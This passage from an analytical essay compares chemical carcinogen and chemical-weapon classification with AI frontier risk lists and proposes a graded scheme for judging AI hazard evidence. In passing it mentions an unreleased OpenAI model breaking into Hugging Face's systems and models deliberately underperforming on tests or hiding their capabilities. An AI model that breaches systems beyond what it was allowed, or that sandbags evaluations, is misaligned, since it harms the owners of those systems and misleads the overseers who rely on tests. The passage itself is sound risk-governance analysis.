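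Doe and colleagues (2022) also dispute that causing cancer is an intrinsic property of a chemical, since it depends on the dose, the route into the body, the duration of exposure and the species. They are right about the biology. Some chemicals cause tumours only by first poisoning an organ, and a dose too small to poison it may be harmless. But a hazard is the potential for harm under some circumstances, so the list entry should specify those circumstances. For example, "can find and exploit unknown security holes when given standard hacking tools" is a more useful description of a model than "dangerous at hacking".

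Another objection is that hazard lists cause bad substitutions. If a classification leads to a ban, manufacturers may switch to a less-studied chemical that turns out to be worse. The AI equivalent would be a user who leaves a closely monitored model because it refuses too much and downloads one without safeguards. This is a good reason to think carefully before attaching a ban to a list, but the list should still identify the first chemical as hazardous.

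The political objection may be the most relevant to AI. Doe and colleagues (2021) cite the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt's observation that governments use hazard arguments to ban chemicals their economies can do without, and risk arguments to keep the ones they need. An AI company could similarly list a capability it doesn't sell because of what the capability could do, and leave out one that its products depend on because its safeguards make harm unlikely. A company can prevent this by choosing between hazard and risk before it considers any candidate, and applying that choice to all of them.

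### The case for them

In 2015 Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists examined the criticisms of IARC's evaluations in *IARC Monographs: 40 Years of Evaluating Carcinogenic Hazards to Humans* and found them unconvincing. They argued that the agency assembles suitable experts who weigh the evidence in a balanced way. If they are right, IARC's hazard findings are reliable, but a reliable yes-or-no label can still be too coarse, which is the toxicologists' complaint.

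A better defence is that hazard identification is only the first step. In their 2020 description of IARC's revised procedures, Samet and colleagues presented identifying carcinogens as an essential first step in preventing cancer. This order is standard in toxicology, and *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, a review from December 2025, also starts with hazard. Exposure differs between countries, jobs and decades, so an international agency that estimated it would have to produce hundreds of estimates and keep revising them. National authorities can apply a single hazard finding to local conditions.

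This argument is strong as long as somebody then assesses the risk from actual exposure, as JECFA did for aspartame. Where nobody does, the public has only the hazard label and will read it as a measure of risk, even if the agency explains in footnotes that it isn't one.

Supporters also appeal to consistency. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* (2016) argued that the EU should identify chemicals that interfere with hormones without considering potency, because it identifies carcinogens that way. That is a weak reason if the rule for carcinogens is a mistake. The EU also has a category for suspected carcinogens, and the paper argues more convincingly that a scheme recognising only confirmed hormone disruptors would give industry, consumers and policymakers no early warning about suspected ones.

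Some evidence also suggests that hazard lists reduce harm without bans. OEHHA credits Proposition 65 with prompting manufacturers to remove the carcinogen trichloroethylene from most correction fluids, and toluene, which can cause birth defects, from many nail products. OEHHA runs the programme, so it is not neutral, and other laws may have contributed. But companies that have to print an embarrassing warning have a reason to look for another ingredient.

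Listing by hazard has the practical advantage of not requiring exposure data. The National Toxicology Program has trouble estimating how many Americans encounter even chemicals that have been on sale for decades. A new product may have no exposure to measure yet, so a body that required exposure data would list it too late.

On balance, the critics have shown that a good hazard list should grade potency and specify circumstances, but not that exposure should decide what is on it. Exposure is more useful afterwards, for deciding how strict the precautions should be and which entries need attention first.

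### Capability as hazard, access as exposure

If a model's capability is the hazard and access to it is the exposure, exposure is more complicated than it is for chemicals, because the person with access is often not the person harmed. A worker who breathes in benzene is the one who may get leukaemia, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers harms patients who may never have used AI. In cases like this, the number of users measures how many people could start an attack but is a poor guide to how many would suffer from it. With manipulation, however, the users themselves may be the victims.

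The current AI lists mix hazard and exposure. OpenAI demoted nuclear capability partly because fissile material is hard to get, which is a fact about the world outside the model. Whether a capability meets OpenAI's severity criterion may also depend on how many people use it. The European code explicitly lists a model's reach among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how exposure affects a list. Suppose one model can find security holes and has a million users, while another can write convincing scam messages and has a billion. The evidence for the two capabilities is equally strong, so they have the same grade. Each year, one in 100,000 users of each model causes a harmful incident.

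| | Finding security holes | Writing scam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Incidents a year | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average damage per incident | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| With safeguards that stop 90% of the security incidents | $100 million | $100 million |
| If the security model leaks to 100 million users, without safeguards | $100 billion | $100 million |

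Both capabilities stay the same throughout the table, but their relative importance changes. If we count only users, the scam capability is a thousand times more important. Once we include the size of each incident, the security capability is ten times worse. Good safeguards on the security model make the two equal, but if that model leaks, it is a thousand times worse than the scam model.

Suppose the developer had set its bar for listing at $500 million of expected damage a year, after safeguards. Neither capability would be on the list before the leak. The developer's framework would not require it to keep testing the security model or to maintain the safeguards that were keeping the damage down. The low figure would then be a reason to remove the safeguards that produced it. This would be like taking nerve agents off the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention because inspectors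 have prevented anyone from using them.

Safeguards that exist because of a listing should therefore never count as a reason against the listing. A developer should assess candidates for its list as if the safeguards were absent, and count them when deciding whether a particular model is ready for release.

An exposure requirement like the one in the Report on Carcinogens could still keep out capabilities that nobody is ever likely to use harmfully. It would have to count foreseeable access as well as present access, including use inside the company that developed the model. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased at the time, so its exposure would have been zero on a list weighted by number of customers.

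Exposure should have much more influence on which safeguards a company improves first. If two capabilities are equally dangerous per user, and the company has time to improve the safeguards for only one of them this month, it should choose the one that a billion people can reach.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Tests of an AI model go out of date as tools and prompting improve, whereas an old animal experiment on benzene can still be good evidence because benzene's toxicity has not changed. A statement about an AI hazard therefore needs a date and a description of the test set-up, and a reassuring result should expire unless somebody repeats the test with newer tools.

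Regulators also set chemical exposure limits on the assumption that nobody is trying to get around them. But people who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its safeguards. When one person finds a phrasing that gets past them, thousands can copy it, so the 90% in the table could fall to 10% in a week.

A limit like California's, one extra cancer in 100,000 people, doesn't transfer well to deliberate misuse, because it is an average over people who aren't trying to increase their own exposure. If a capability could help someone start an epidemic, the average user hardly matters, since one determined user may be enough. Averages are more informative about harms from ordinary use, such as bad advice, because those users aren't working against the safeguards.

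The comparison is also weaker for harms that exist only at scale. A dose of poison can kill one person whether or not anyone else takes it. A model that shifts one voter's opinion slightly has done little harm, but the same shift in ten million voters could decide an election. The number of people reached is then part of what makes the capability dangerous, so the description of the hazard has to include it. This differs from weighting the entry by a model's current number of users, because it considers the scale the capability might plausibly reach.

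Finally, regulators can usually reduce exposure to a chemical after discovering a mistake. Once they ban sales and factories stop making it, people gradually encounter less of it, although this can take a long time, as it did with mirex. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and nobody can retrieve every copy. The developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, provided nobody has stolen it. Before publishing weights, a developer should estimate exposure by counting everyone who could eventually run the model and assuming its safeguards will be removed, because it cannot limit access afterward.

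## Grading the evidence that a hazard is real

A body that lists by hazard has to decide how much evidence it needs to accept that a hazard exists. IARC has detailed rules for this in its Preamble, the rulebook for its assessments. Under the 2019 edition, a panel of experts grades each kind of evidence separately, then uses a table to turn the grades into an overall classification.

IARC's groups reflect only the strength of the evidence, so IARC gives "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic" no numerical meaning. It uses "probably" when the evidence is stronger than for "possibly".

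### IARC's three evidence streams

The panel meets for about eight days. It considers studies of cancer in people and in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about what an agent does inside the body that could lead to cancer.

The human evidence is sufficient if people exposed to the agent get more cancer and the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding means another factor explains the link, as when heavy drinkers also smoke.) The evidence is limited if a causal link is credible but the panel can't rule out those other explanations. It is inadequate if the studies are too weak or inconsistent to support a conclusion, or if there are no studies.

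The animal evidence is sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-run study can be enough if tumours increase in both sexes. A single study that does not meet this standard usually counts as limited evidence, as does one that finds only benign tumours.

Mechanistic evidence is strong if results from several experimental systems agree and make sense together. The panel also records whether the strong evidence came from people exposed to the agent, human cells and tissues, or other systems such as rodents. If there is strong evidence that the way an agent causes tumours in animals does not operate in people, the panel discounts those tumours.

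The panel looks up the combination of grades in a table, which in simplified form is:

| Human studies | Animal studies | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | 1 (carcinogenic) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in cells or other systems, or weaker | 2A (probably carcinogenic) |
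| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Not needed | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B (possibly carcinogenic) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other systems, or weaker | 2B |
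| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in people | 2B |
| Any other combination | | | 3 (not classifiable) |

The panel can place an agent in Group 1 based on human studies alone, but not on animal studies alone. It may depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why. When members disagree substantially about the science, IARC may publish the alternative interpretations and how much support each had.

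Before 2019, human and animal studies determined a preliminary group and mechanistic studies could only adjust it, as *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity* explains. The new Preamble treats all three streams of evidence equally.

### The key characteristics of carcinogens

Thousands of laboratory studies may bear on how a chemical could cause cancer, and a panel without a fixed method could easily pick the ones that fit its favourite theory. *Key Characteristics of Carcinogens as a Basis for Organizing Data on Mechanisms* (Smith, Guyton and colleagues, 2015) describes IARC's solution. At two workshops in 2012, experts looked for properties that established human carcinogens share. They began with 24, decided this was too many to be practical, and merged them into ten.

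Three of the ten concern damage to the cell's molecules. A carcinogen may react chemically with DNA and proteins, damage DNA, or interfere with DNA repair. It may also change which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence (an epigenetic change), cause oxidative stress or chronic inflammation, suppress the immune system, or act on receptors such as those for hormones. Finally, it may make cells able to divide indefinitely, or it may change how cells multiply, die or get nutrients.

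Reviewers search the literature for each property in turn, so they have to look at mechanisms they might otherwise ignore. Smith and colleagues found evidence of eight properties in a literature of more than 1,800 studies on benzene. The panel that assessed glyphosate found strong evidence of two.

The method's weakness is that the experts derived the list from known carcinogens, so they learned which properties carcinogens often have but not how often harmless chemicals share them. Suppose 90% of carcinogens cause oxidative stress, but so do 60% of harmless chemicals (both figures are invented). Finding oxidative stress would then multiply the odds that a chemical causes cancer by only 90/60 = 1.5.

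IARC recognises this problem for oxidative stress, which it tells panels to interpret cautiously unless they also find other key characteristics. The American Chemistry Council argues that other characteristics need the same caution, and the same arithmetic does apply to them.

### European and American grades

The EU and the US put similar evidence under different labels. The EU uses Category 1A for known human carcinogens, a classification based mostly on human studies, and Category 1B for presumed ones, based mostly on animal studies. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is not convincing enough for 1A or 1B. To list a substance as a "known" carcinogen, the US requires sufficient evidence from studies in humans, which can include studies of tissue from exposed people. It requires less to list one as "reasonably anticipated" to be a carcinogen, such as limited human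 evidence or sufficient animal evidence.

If a chemical clearly causes tumours in animals but there is no useful evidence from people or about its mechanism, Europe would therefore classify it as "presumed" to cause cancer, the US as "reasonably anticipated" to do so, and IARC as only "possibly carcinogenic". The three bodies could agree about every study and still give the public quite different impressions.

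### How PFOA reached the top group

PFOA is one of the "forever chemicals", industrial substances that are extremely hard to break down. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic in 2014, according to *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid*. In November 2023 a new panel moved it to Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), although the evidence of cancer in people was still limited.

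IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) reports that three studies of partly overlapping populations linked PFOA to kidney cancer, as did a study of a fourth population, but studies of two other populations found no overall link. Two studies, one with significant limitations, linked PFOA to testicular cancer. The panel could not rule out other explanations.

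The animal evidence was sufficient because tumours increased in both sexes in one rat study run to recognised laboratory standards. The mechanistic evidence was strong because exposed people had epigenetic changes and weaker immune systems, with more infections and poorer responses to vaccines. An agent with limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people belongs in Group 1, as shown in the second row of the table.

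Cancer Research UK (2023) told its readers that the decision to place PFOA in Group 1 did not rest on strong evidence of more cancer cases among people exposed to it. This was useful to explain, because readers who knew that smoking was also in Group 1 would probably have assumed that it did.

The same panel assessed a related chemical, PFOS, and found equally strong mechanistic evidence. But in the rat study of PFOS, tumours increased only in females, so the animal evidence was limited. With inadequate human evidence as well, PFOS went into Group 2B. Working through the table with different grades shows how much depended on a few results:

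| | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
| Actual classification | 1 | 2B |
| If the rat tumours had increased in one sex only | 2A | 2B |
| If the rat tumours had increased in both sexes | 1 | 1 |
| If the mechanistic evidence had been inadequate | 2A | 3 |

Tumours in male rats would have moved PFOS from "possibly carcinogenic" to the top group. Any scheme with cut-offs will have some sensitivity of this kind, but readers should be able to see when a classification depends on a single study.

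*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments*, a 2024 commentary, argues that the panel overstated the evidence behind the classifications. According to the commentary, the statistically significant results in animals were driven by benign tumours, and the panel used the key characteristics as a checklist without properly considering the studies' quality or relevance to people.

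The complaint about benign tumours is the weaker of the two, because IARC's rules allow a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones. The complaint about the checklist is more serious. Smith and colleagues themselves report that IARC's earlier review of known carcinogens found only limited evidence that epigenetic changes caused the cancers. Suppressing the immune system can cause cancer, as HIV and some transplant drugs do, but it especially raises the risk of lymphoma, whereas the human studies of PFOA pointed to cancers of the kidney and testis. The mechanistic evidence shows that PFOA has effects in people that carcinogens often have, but not that it causes cancer through those effects.

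This doesn't make the classification unreasonable, since the panel also had evidence of tumours in animals and some signs of cancer in people. PFOA was also not the first such case. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* describes how IARC moved TCDD, a dioxin, into Group 1 in 1997, when animal and mechanistic evidence supported limited human data. But the label "Group 1" doesn't distinguish such cases from tobacco. IARC therefore publishes the grade for each stream of evidence next to the overall group, and anyone who grades AI hazards should do the same.

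### Harms that have not happened yet

IARC put PFOA in Group 1 without proof from human cancers, which would have required waiting until more people had become ill. It instead accepted evidence that PFOA causes cancer in animals and that some of the early steps towards cancer occur in exposed people.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. A model might carry out the hardest part of an attack against a realistic copy of the target, while a separate study finds that ordinary users get much further with the model's help than without it. With both results, nobody would need to wait for a successful attack to judge that the hazard is real. OpenAI accepts this principle in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, which says that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

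IARC drew the key characteristics from more than a hundred established human carcinogens, but AI researchers have no comparable collection of AI catastrophes from which to learn what dangerous capabilities have in common. The best substitute is probably the record of attacks and frauds attempted without AI, including those that failed. If most would-be attackers failed at the same step, a model that helps with that step deserves more concern than one that helps with steps they could already manage.

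### Why "not classifiable" does not mean safe

Group 3 is IARC's largest group, with 498 of the 1,060 agents classified as of July 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026). The Preamble states that a Group 3 classification is not a finding of safety and often reflects significant gaps in research.

IARC's Group 3 mixes agents that hardly anyone has studied with agents that scientists have studied thoroughly without finding a problem. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals* (2019) estimated that about a quarter of the chemicals in Group 3 belonged in the "probably not carcinogenic" group, which then contained only caprolactam. IARC abolished that group the same year. A panel may now add a sentence to a Group 3 classification describing the agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic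 activity. This helps, but people quote the group much more often than the added sentence.

To justify that sentence, animal tests must cover both sexes of at least two species, and either human studies or strong negative mechanistic evidence must support the same conclusion. Human studies count only if several good ones cover the full range of exposure and agree with each other. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, people and exposures studied, and the panel can never exclude a very small risk.

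For AI, "we found no evidence that the model can do this" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that several expert teams spent weeks trying to get the model to do it, or that someone ran a multiple-choice test in an afternoon.

A lack of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If a kind of catastrophe happens at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which is below 5% only when *r* × *n* is greater than about 3. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above roughly one a year. Ruling out a rate of one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

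### A proposed grading scheme for AI

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already tells companies to gather several kinds of evidence. The methods it mentions include reviewing incident databases, testing models, studying how much a model helps people, and modelling how harm could come about. But the code doesn't set a common scale for grading this evidence.

The following scheme is a proposal, modelled on IARC's. It has four evidence streams:

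| | Sufficient | Limited | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | Investigators have documented several cases of serious harm and shown that AI made the difference | AI played a part, but the harm was small or the culprits might have managed without it | No cases, or only anecdotes |
| Controlled studies with people | Two independent studies, or one large one, find that people with the model do clearly better at a realistic task | One small study, or a task much easier than the real one | No comparison group, or too few participants to tell |
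| Model evaluations | Different kinds of test from separate teams agree, and at least one resembles real conditions | A single benchmark, or tests of knowledge alone | Scores could reflect leaked answers, refusals or deliberate underperformance |
| Checked causal pathway | Outside experts have checked every step, and someone has demonstrated the hardest one under realistic conditions | Outside experts find every step credible, but nobody has demonstrated the hardest | Nobody outside the team has checked it, or a step is missing |

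Controlled studies are the nearest thing to a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with the model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare the results. These studies matter less, and evaluations more, for capabilities that a model uses by itself, such as copying itself to other servers.

The overall grade is the highest one for which the evidence qualifies:

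| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Established | Sufficient incidents, or a sufficient pathway together with sufficient studies or evaluations |
| Probable | One stream sufficient and another at least limited |
| Possible | One stream sufficient, or two limited |
| Unresolved | Anything less |

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether a model could help a beginner shut down a regional power grid. Nobody has done this, so the incident evidence is inadequate. In one small study, beginners with the model got further into a simulated grid than beginners with a search engine, which is limited evidence. Two teams ran different tests, one on a replica of a control system, and both found that the model could do the technical work, so the evaluation evidence is sufficient. Grid engineers consider every step of the pathway credible, but nobody has demonstrated the hardest one,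 getting from the office network into the control system. Taken together, these findings make the hazard probable.

If another team then demonstrates that step on a full-scale replica, the pathway becomes sufficient and the hazard is established, even though no grid has gone down. PFOA took the same route. The demonstration counts only towards the pathway, because also counting it as an evaluation would count the same result twice.

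The comparison of PFOA with PFOS also suggests that graders should name any single result that would change the overall grade if it were wrong. In the example, this would be the demonstration on the full-scale replica, and somebody should try to repeat it before the company makes expensive decisions based on it.

A developer could also add a note like IARC's when several teams have tested thoroughly for a capability and not found it. The note should have an expiry date, as should any reassuring result about a model.

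### When an evaluation deserves to count

The European code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, so a test lacks it if, for example, the answers were in the model's training data. A test has external validity if its score predicts what would happen outside the test. A model might answer 95% of questions about laboratory faults correctly and still be little help to a beginner who can't describe what has gone wrong.

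Testers can also miss an ability because they didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Under the code, companies must match the effort and skill of the people who might misuse the model, and fix software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the score. It gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Companies must also give the regulator at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the flattering ones.

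OpenAI's automated tests measure "proxies", its term for things that approximate the dangerous ability. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and it can check the results with laboratory studies. This is sensible, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. Readers have to look for them in the documents that accompany each model.

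The clearest sign of bad grading is a verdict based on a single benchmark. If a company calls a hazard unproven because a model scored 40% on one test, it should be able to explain what a dangerous model would have scored and how it knows. A passing score that changes after the results come in is also suspicious, as is a summary that reports "inadequate evidence" as "no evidence of risk".

A subtler mistake is to confuse the amount of research with the strength of the evidence. Smith and colleagues warn that one mechanism may look better supported than another because scientists spent more money investigating it. AI companies have tested far more for biological and cyber capabilities than for some others, so biological and cyber hazards would look better documented even if the other hazards were equally real.

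### Does a hazard have to be measurable?

OpenAI's measurability criterion requires evaluations that the company "can construct or adopt". On a generous reading, a capability qualifies if somebody could build a good test for it, and few capabilities would fail. In its announcement, however, OpenAI described Tracked Categories as areas "where we have mature evaluations", which suggests the tests should already exist.

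The criterion makes one of the four streams compulsory. IARC has no such rule, and doesn't require animal studies when the human evidence is sufficient. Read literally, OpenAI's criteria could exclude a capability that had already caused several disasters, if nobody had found a way to test for it before release. OpenAI would presumably list it anyway, but then it would not be applying the criterion as written.

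There is a reasonable case for leaving unmeasurable hazards off the list. Listing a capability commits the company to act when a model crosses a threshold, and without a test nobody can tell when that happens. Staff would have to argue at every release about whether the model had crossed it, or they might adopt a poor test, and the public would hear that each new model was "below the threshold" when nobody knew.

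But this argument is about thresholds and has no bearing on whether the hazard is real. It also rewards companies for not developing tests, because a company never has to list a capability it has no test for, and it doesn't have to develop the test while the capability is off the list. The hazards that are hardest to measure could also be among the worst, particularly if a model can hide its capabilities.

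OpenAI does not apply the criterion very strictly. In its biological and chemical category, it prioritizes the biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means that a chemical capability can count as measurable because of biological tests. OpenAI was stricter about nuclear capability, which it demoted partly because of classified information. Yet the European code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which test models on unclassified problems instead.

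The European code requires a company to identify a systemic risk first and then define measurable levels for it. If such levels don't suit the risk, the company may use other criteria, except for four specified risks, which must have measurable levels. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so a company can't drop it just because there is no test for it. But a company legally required to measure a risk may settle for whatever is easiest to measure.

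A lower tier with a duty to develop tests avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's Research Categories come close, but the framework sets no deadlines for developing the tests, so a capability could stay there for years while models improved. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* reports that its author asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the removal of persuasion, and that o3 recommended restoring it as at least a Research Category. That tier was an obvious option for a capability whose measurement was in doubt, though o3's recommendation isn't evidence about the hazard.

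The evidence grade should determine what happens when no test exists. A possible or probable hazard belongs in the lower tier, with a named person responsible for developing a test, a public deadline, and a review when the deadline passes. For a probable hazard, the company should also have some safeguards in the meantime. If the hazard is established, the company should list it fully and assume that its most capable models have crossed the threshold until someone can show otherwise.

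That last rule is strict, but it resembles the cautious upper limit that OpenAI may assume for models that underperform on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI also tightened its monitoring of Astra after concluding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, while it still called the evidence "preliminary".

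## Setting the conditions for entry: severity, novelty, reversibility and legitimate use

A hazard can be real and still not belong on a frontier risk list. Models help students cheat in exams, but nobody proposes to halt a model's development because of it. After grading the evidence, a body therefore still needs conditions for deciding which hazards justify the expense of testing and safeguards. OpenAI's conditions cover how severe the harm is, whether it is new and whether anyone could repair it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's criteria also include how much legitimate use a chemical has, but none of the AI companies' criteria mention legitimate use.

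### How much harm is enough

The severity threshold OpenAI set for itself in the Preparedness Framework is far higher than the one in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. If "thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for financial damage.

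| | Preparedness Framework | Governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| How to count | No period or number of incidents stated | In a single incident |
| Damage equivalent to one casualty | About $100 million | About $20 million |

The last row is the financial figure divided by the casualty figure. It suggests that purely economic harms qualify less easily under the Preparedness Framework, even allowing for its higher thresholds. The governance framework's casualty figure covers only deaths, even though the Californian law it was written to satisfy also counts serious injuries.

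The NotPetya malware of 2017, often described as the most costly cyberattack in history, did roughly $10 billion of damage, which is ten times the lower threshold and a twentieth of the higher one. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, too few to meet either threshold.

The higher bar is less restrictive than these comparisons suggest, because OpenAI applies it to the worst plausible scenario in a category. Cybersecurity qualifies because an attack on power grids could be far worse than NotPetya. Once cybersecurity is on the list, the tests and safeguards also help against ordinary ransomware. The bar excludes only categories whose worst plausible case falls short of it. Fraud may be one of these, because a single fraud that would cost $200 billion is hard to describe, although Meta included very large-scale scams on its list.

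OpenAI justifies the high bar by saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is reasonable for a list that can stop a model's development. But no threat model is accurate enough to distinguish 1,000 deaths from 2,000, so decisions near the bar will depend on assumptions that outsiders can't check. Using both bars would be better, with lighter duties for categories that clear only the lower one.

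### Harm that arrives in small pieces

Measuring harm by incident works badly when the harm is spread over many people. In one hypothetical case, AI-run scams take $2,000 each from 10 million people in a year. The total is $20 billion, but the largest incident is $2,000. In another, a model's bad medical advice raises the risk of dying by one in a million per year for each of a billion users, which causes 1,000 extra deaths a year, each a separate incident. Tobacco causes about a million cancer deaths a year and would not qualify under a rule that counted single incidents.

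Lawmakers still have good reasons to count by incident. A company needs to know when it must report something, and investigators can trace one attack to a model much more easily than they can trace 10 million small losses. These reasons support using incidents to trigger reporting duties, but they have little to do with which dangers a company should study beforehand.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't restrict severity to single incidents, so the scams, at $20 billion a year, could reach its threshold after ten years. But it doesn't specify a period for adding up losses, so someone could get fraud onto the list or keep it off by choosing how many years to count. A severity criterion should specify a period, such as any 12 months, alongside the figure for a single incident.

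The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* avoids the problem by not using a number. Companies must consider risks such as harm to public mental health, harm to democratic processes and the concentration of power, which nobody would measure by incident. A company can decide that such a risk isn't systemic, but only after considering it.

### Does the harm have to be new?

OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes harms that people could already cause without frontier AI. If a model only repeats information available in any public library, restricting it makes it less useful and protects nobody. The criterion also keeps an annual total of harm from including long-standing social problems just because they involve a computer.

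Novelty is hard to judge because the same harm can be described in different ways. Under OpenAI's wording, the outcome must be impossible "as described", including at that scale, by that kind of perpetrator or for that cost. If a capability let one person defraud people through a million personalised phone conversations a day in forty languages, the outcome could be described as fraud, which is not new, or as fraud on that scale, which is. The criterion doesn't specify which description to use.

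In its detailed descriptions of the categories it kept, OpenAI sets the High thresholds at capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors". Its example for biology and chemistry is more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents. An increase in an existing harm can therefore count as net new. This reading is sensible, but it would also admit many capabilities that OpenAI has left off its list.

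A company could make the criterion harder to bend by setting a numerical threshold before considering any candidate. It could require, for instance, that AI cut the cost of causing the harm at least tenfold, or increase the number of people able to cause it at least tenfold. A fraud operation with 500 staff earning $20,000 each costs $10 million a year in wages. If a model did the same work for $100,000, the cost would fall a hundredfold and the harm would meet the criterion.

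The baseline year matters too. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but AI self-improvement against its researchers' productivity in 2024. According to the LessWrong commentary on the framework, a 2021 baseline would already have put OpenAI's models very close to the High threshold for self-improvement when the framework came out. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. For example, a 2026 study that limits its control group to 2021 tools has to find a search engine without AI answers.

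History counts in almost the opposite way under the guidelines of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the first reason to put a chemical on the strictest schedule is that somebody has already made or used it as a weapon. The difference is partly justified, because the treaty is meant to prevent all chemical weapons, whereas an AI company is responsible only for what its model adds. But past attacks also show that some people want to cause the harm, so a record of attempts should count towards plausibility, even when it weakens the case for novelty.

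### Is there time to repair it?

The fifth criterion requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. Testing before release is most valuable when a response after release would come too late. If a harm builds up slowly and society can repair it, the developer can change the model, legislators can act and courts can award victims compensation. Leaving such harms to these slower remedies also keeps the list short.

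The criterion excludes almost nothing that kills people, because death is irreversible. It mainly affects which kinds of damage to money, institutions and rights qualify. The wording is ambiguous even for deaths, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether the harm already done or the harm still to come has to be irremediable. In the example of bad medical advice, the deaths that have happened are irremediable, but the developer could prevent later ones by correcting the model.

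Under European chemical regulation, by contrast, a delay before the effects appear is one of the factors that can help to show that a substance is of very high concern, according to *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU* (2020), a review of the case law by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that favours strict regulation. A harm that people feel at once at least gives them a warning, but if a solvent makes people ill only after fifteen years, a whole workforce may have breathed it before anyone suspects a problem.

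A harm can also be repairable in principle and still do enormous damage before anyone repairs it. The damage from a steady harm is roughly

annual damage × (years until someone notices + years until someone fixes it).

If a harm costs $30 billion a year, goes unnoticed for three years and takes another four to fix, it costs 30 × 7 = $210 billion in total, which is over OpenAI's bar for severity. A sudden disaster that cost the same amount would meet the fifth criterion, but this slower harm would not.

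A better criterion would be how much damage a harm is likely to do before a realistic response stops it. Sudden and irreversible harms would still score highly, and slow harms would qualify if the institutions that should deal with them are even slower. The criterion would also cover harms that weaken the response itself. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for tracking self-improvement, which could produce new risks faster than its oversight practices could identify them.

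### Threats that nobody has described

All of these criteria apply to outcomes that somebody has already described. The LessWrong commentary argues that defending only against moves the defenders can describe in detail is doomed, particularly when a model acts on its own and could find a route its developers never thought of. The breach of Hugging Face lends this some support, because it surprised OpenAI even though the company had tracked cybersecurity for years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said afterwards that "for AI, you should expect the unexpected," according to The Next Web.

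Nobody can build a test for a danger they can't describe, and if vague unease were enough to list a capability, every capability would qualify.

Testing is only one result of putting a capability on a list. A developer can't set a threshold for a capability without a description of it, but it can still accept a general duty to investigate surprises and to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous in some unlisted way. Two bodies of chemical law separate these duties in different ways.

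### Legitimate use under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a use that the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or research. A chemical therefore doesn't have to be on a list for its use as a weapon to be illegal. Chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, is on none of the treaty's three schedules, but an army that releases it over a town still breaks the treaty.

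The schedules have a narrower job. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they identify chemicals for verification, meaning declarations and inspections, and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Each schedule has guidelines that member states must take into account when they consider adding a chemical:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use as a weapon | Counts towards listing | Not mentioned | Counts towards listing |
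| Toxicity | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| Role in making scheduled chemicals | Used in the last step | Used in the last step, or otherwise important | Important |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

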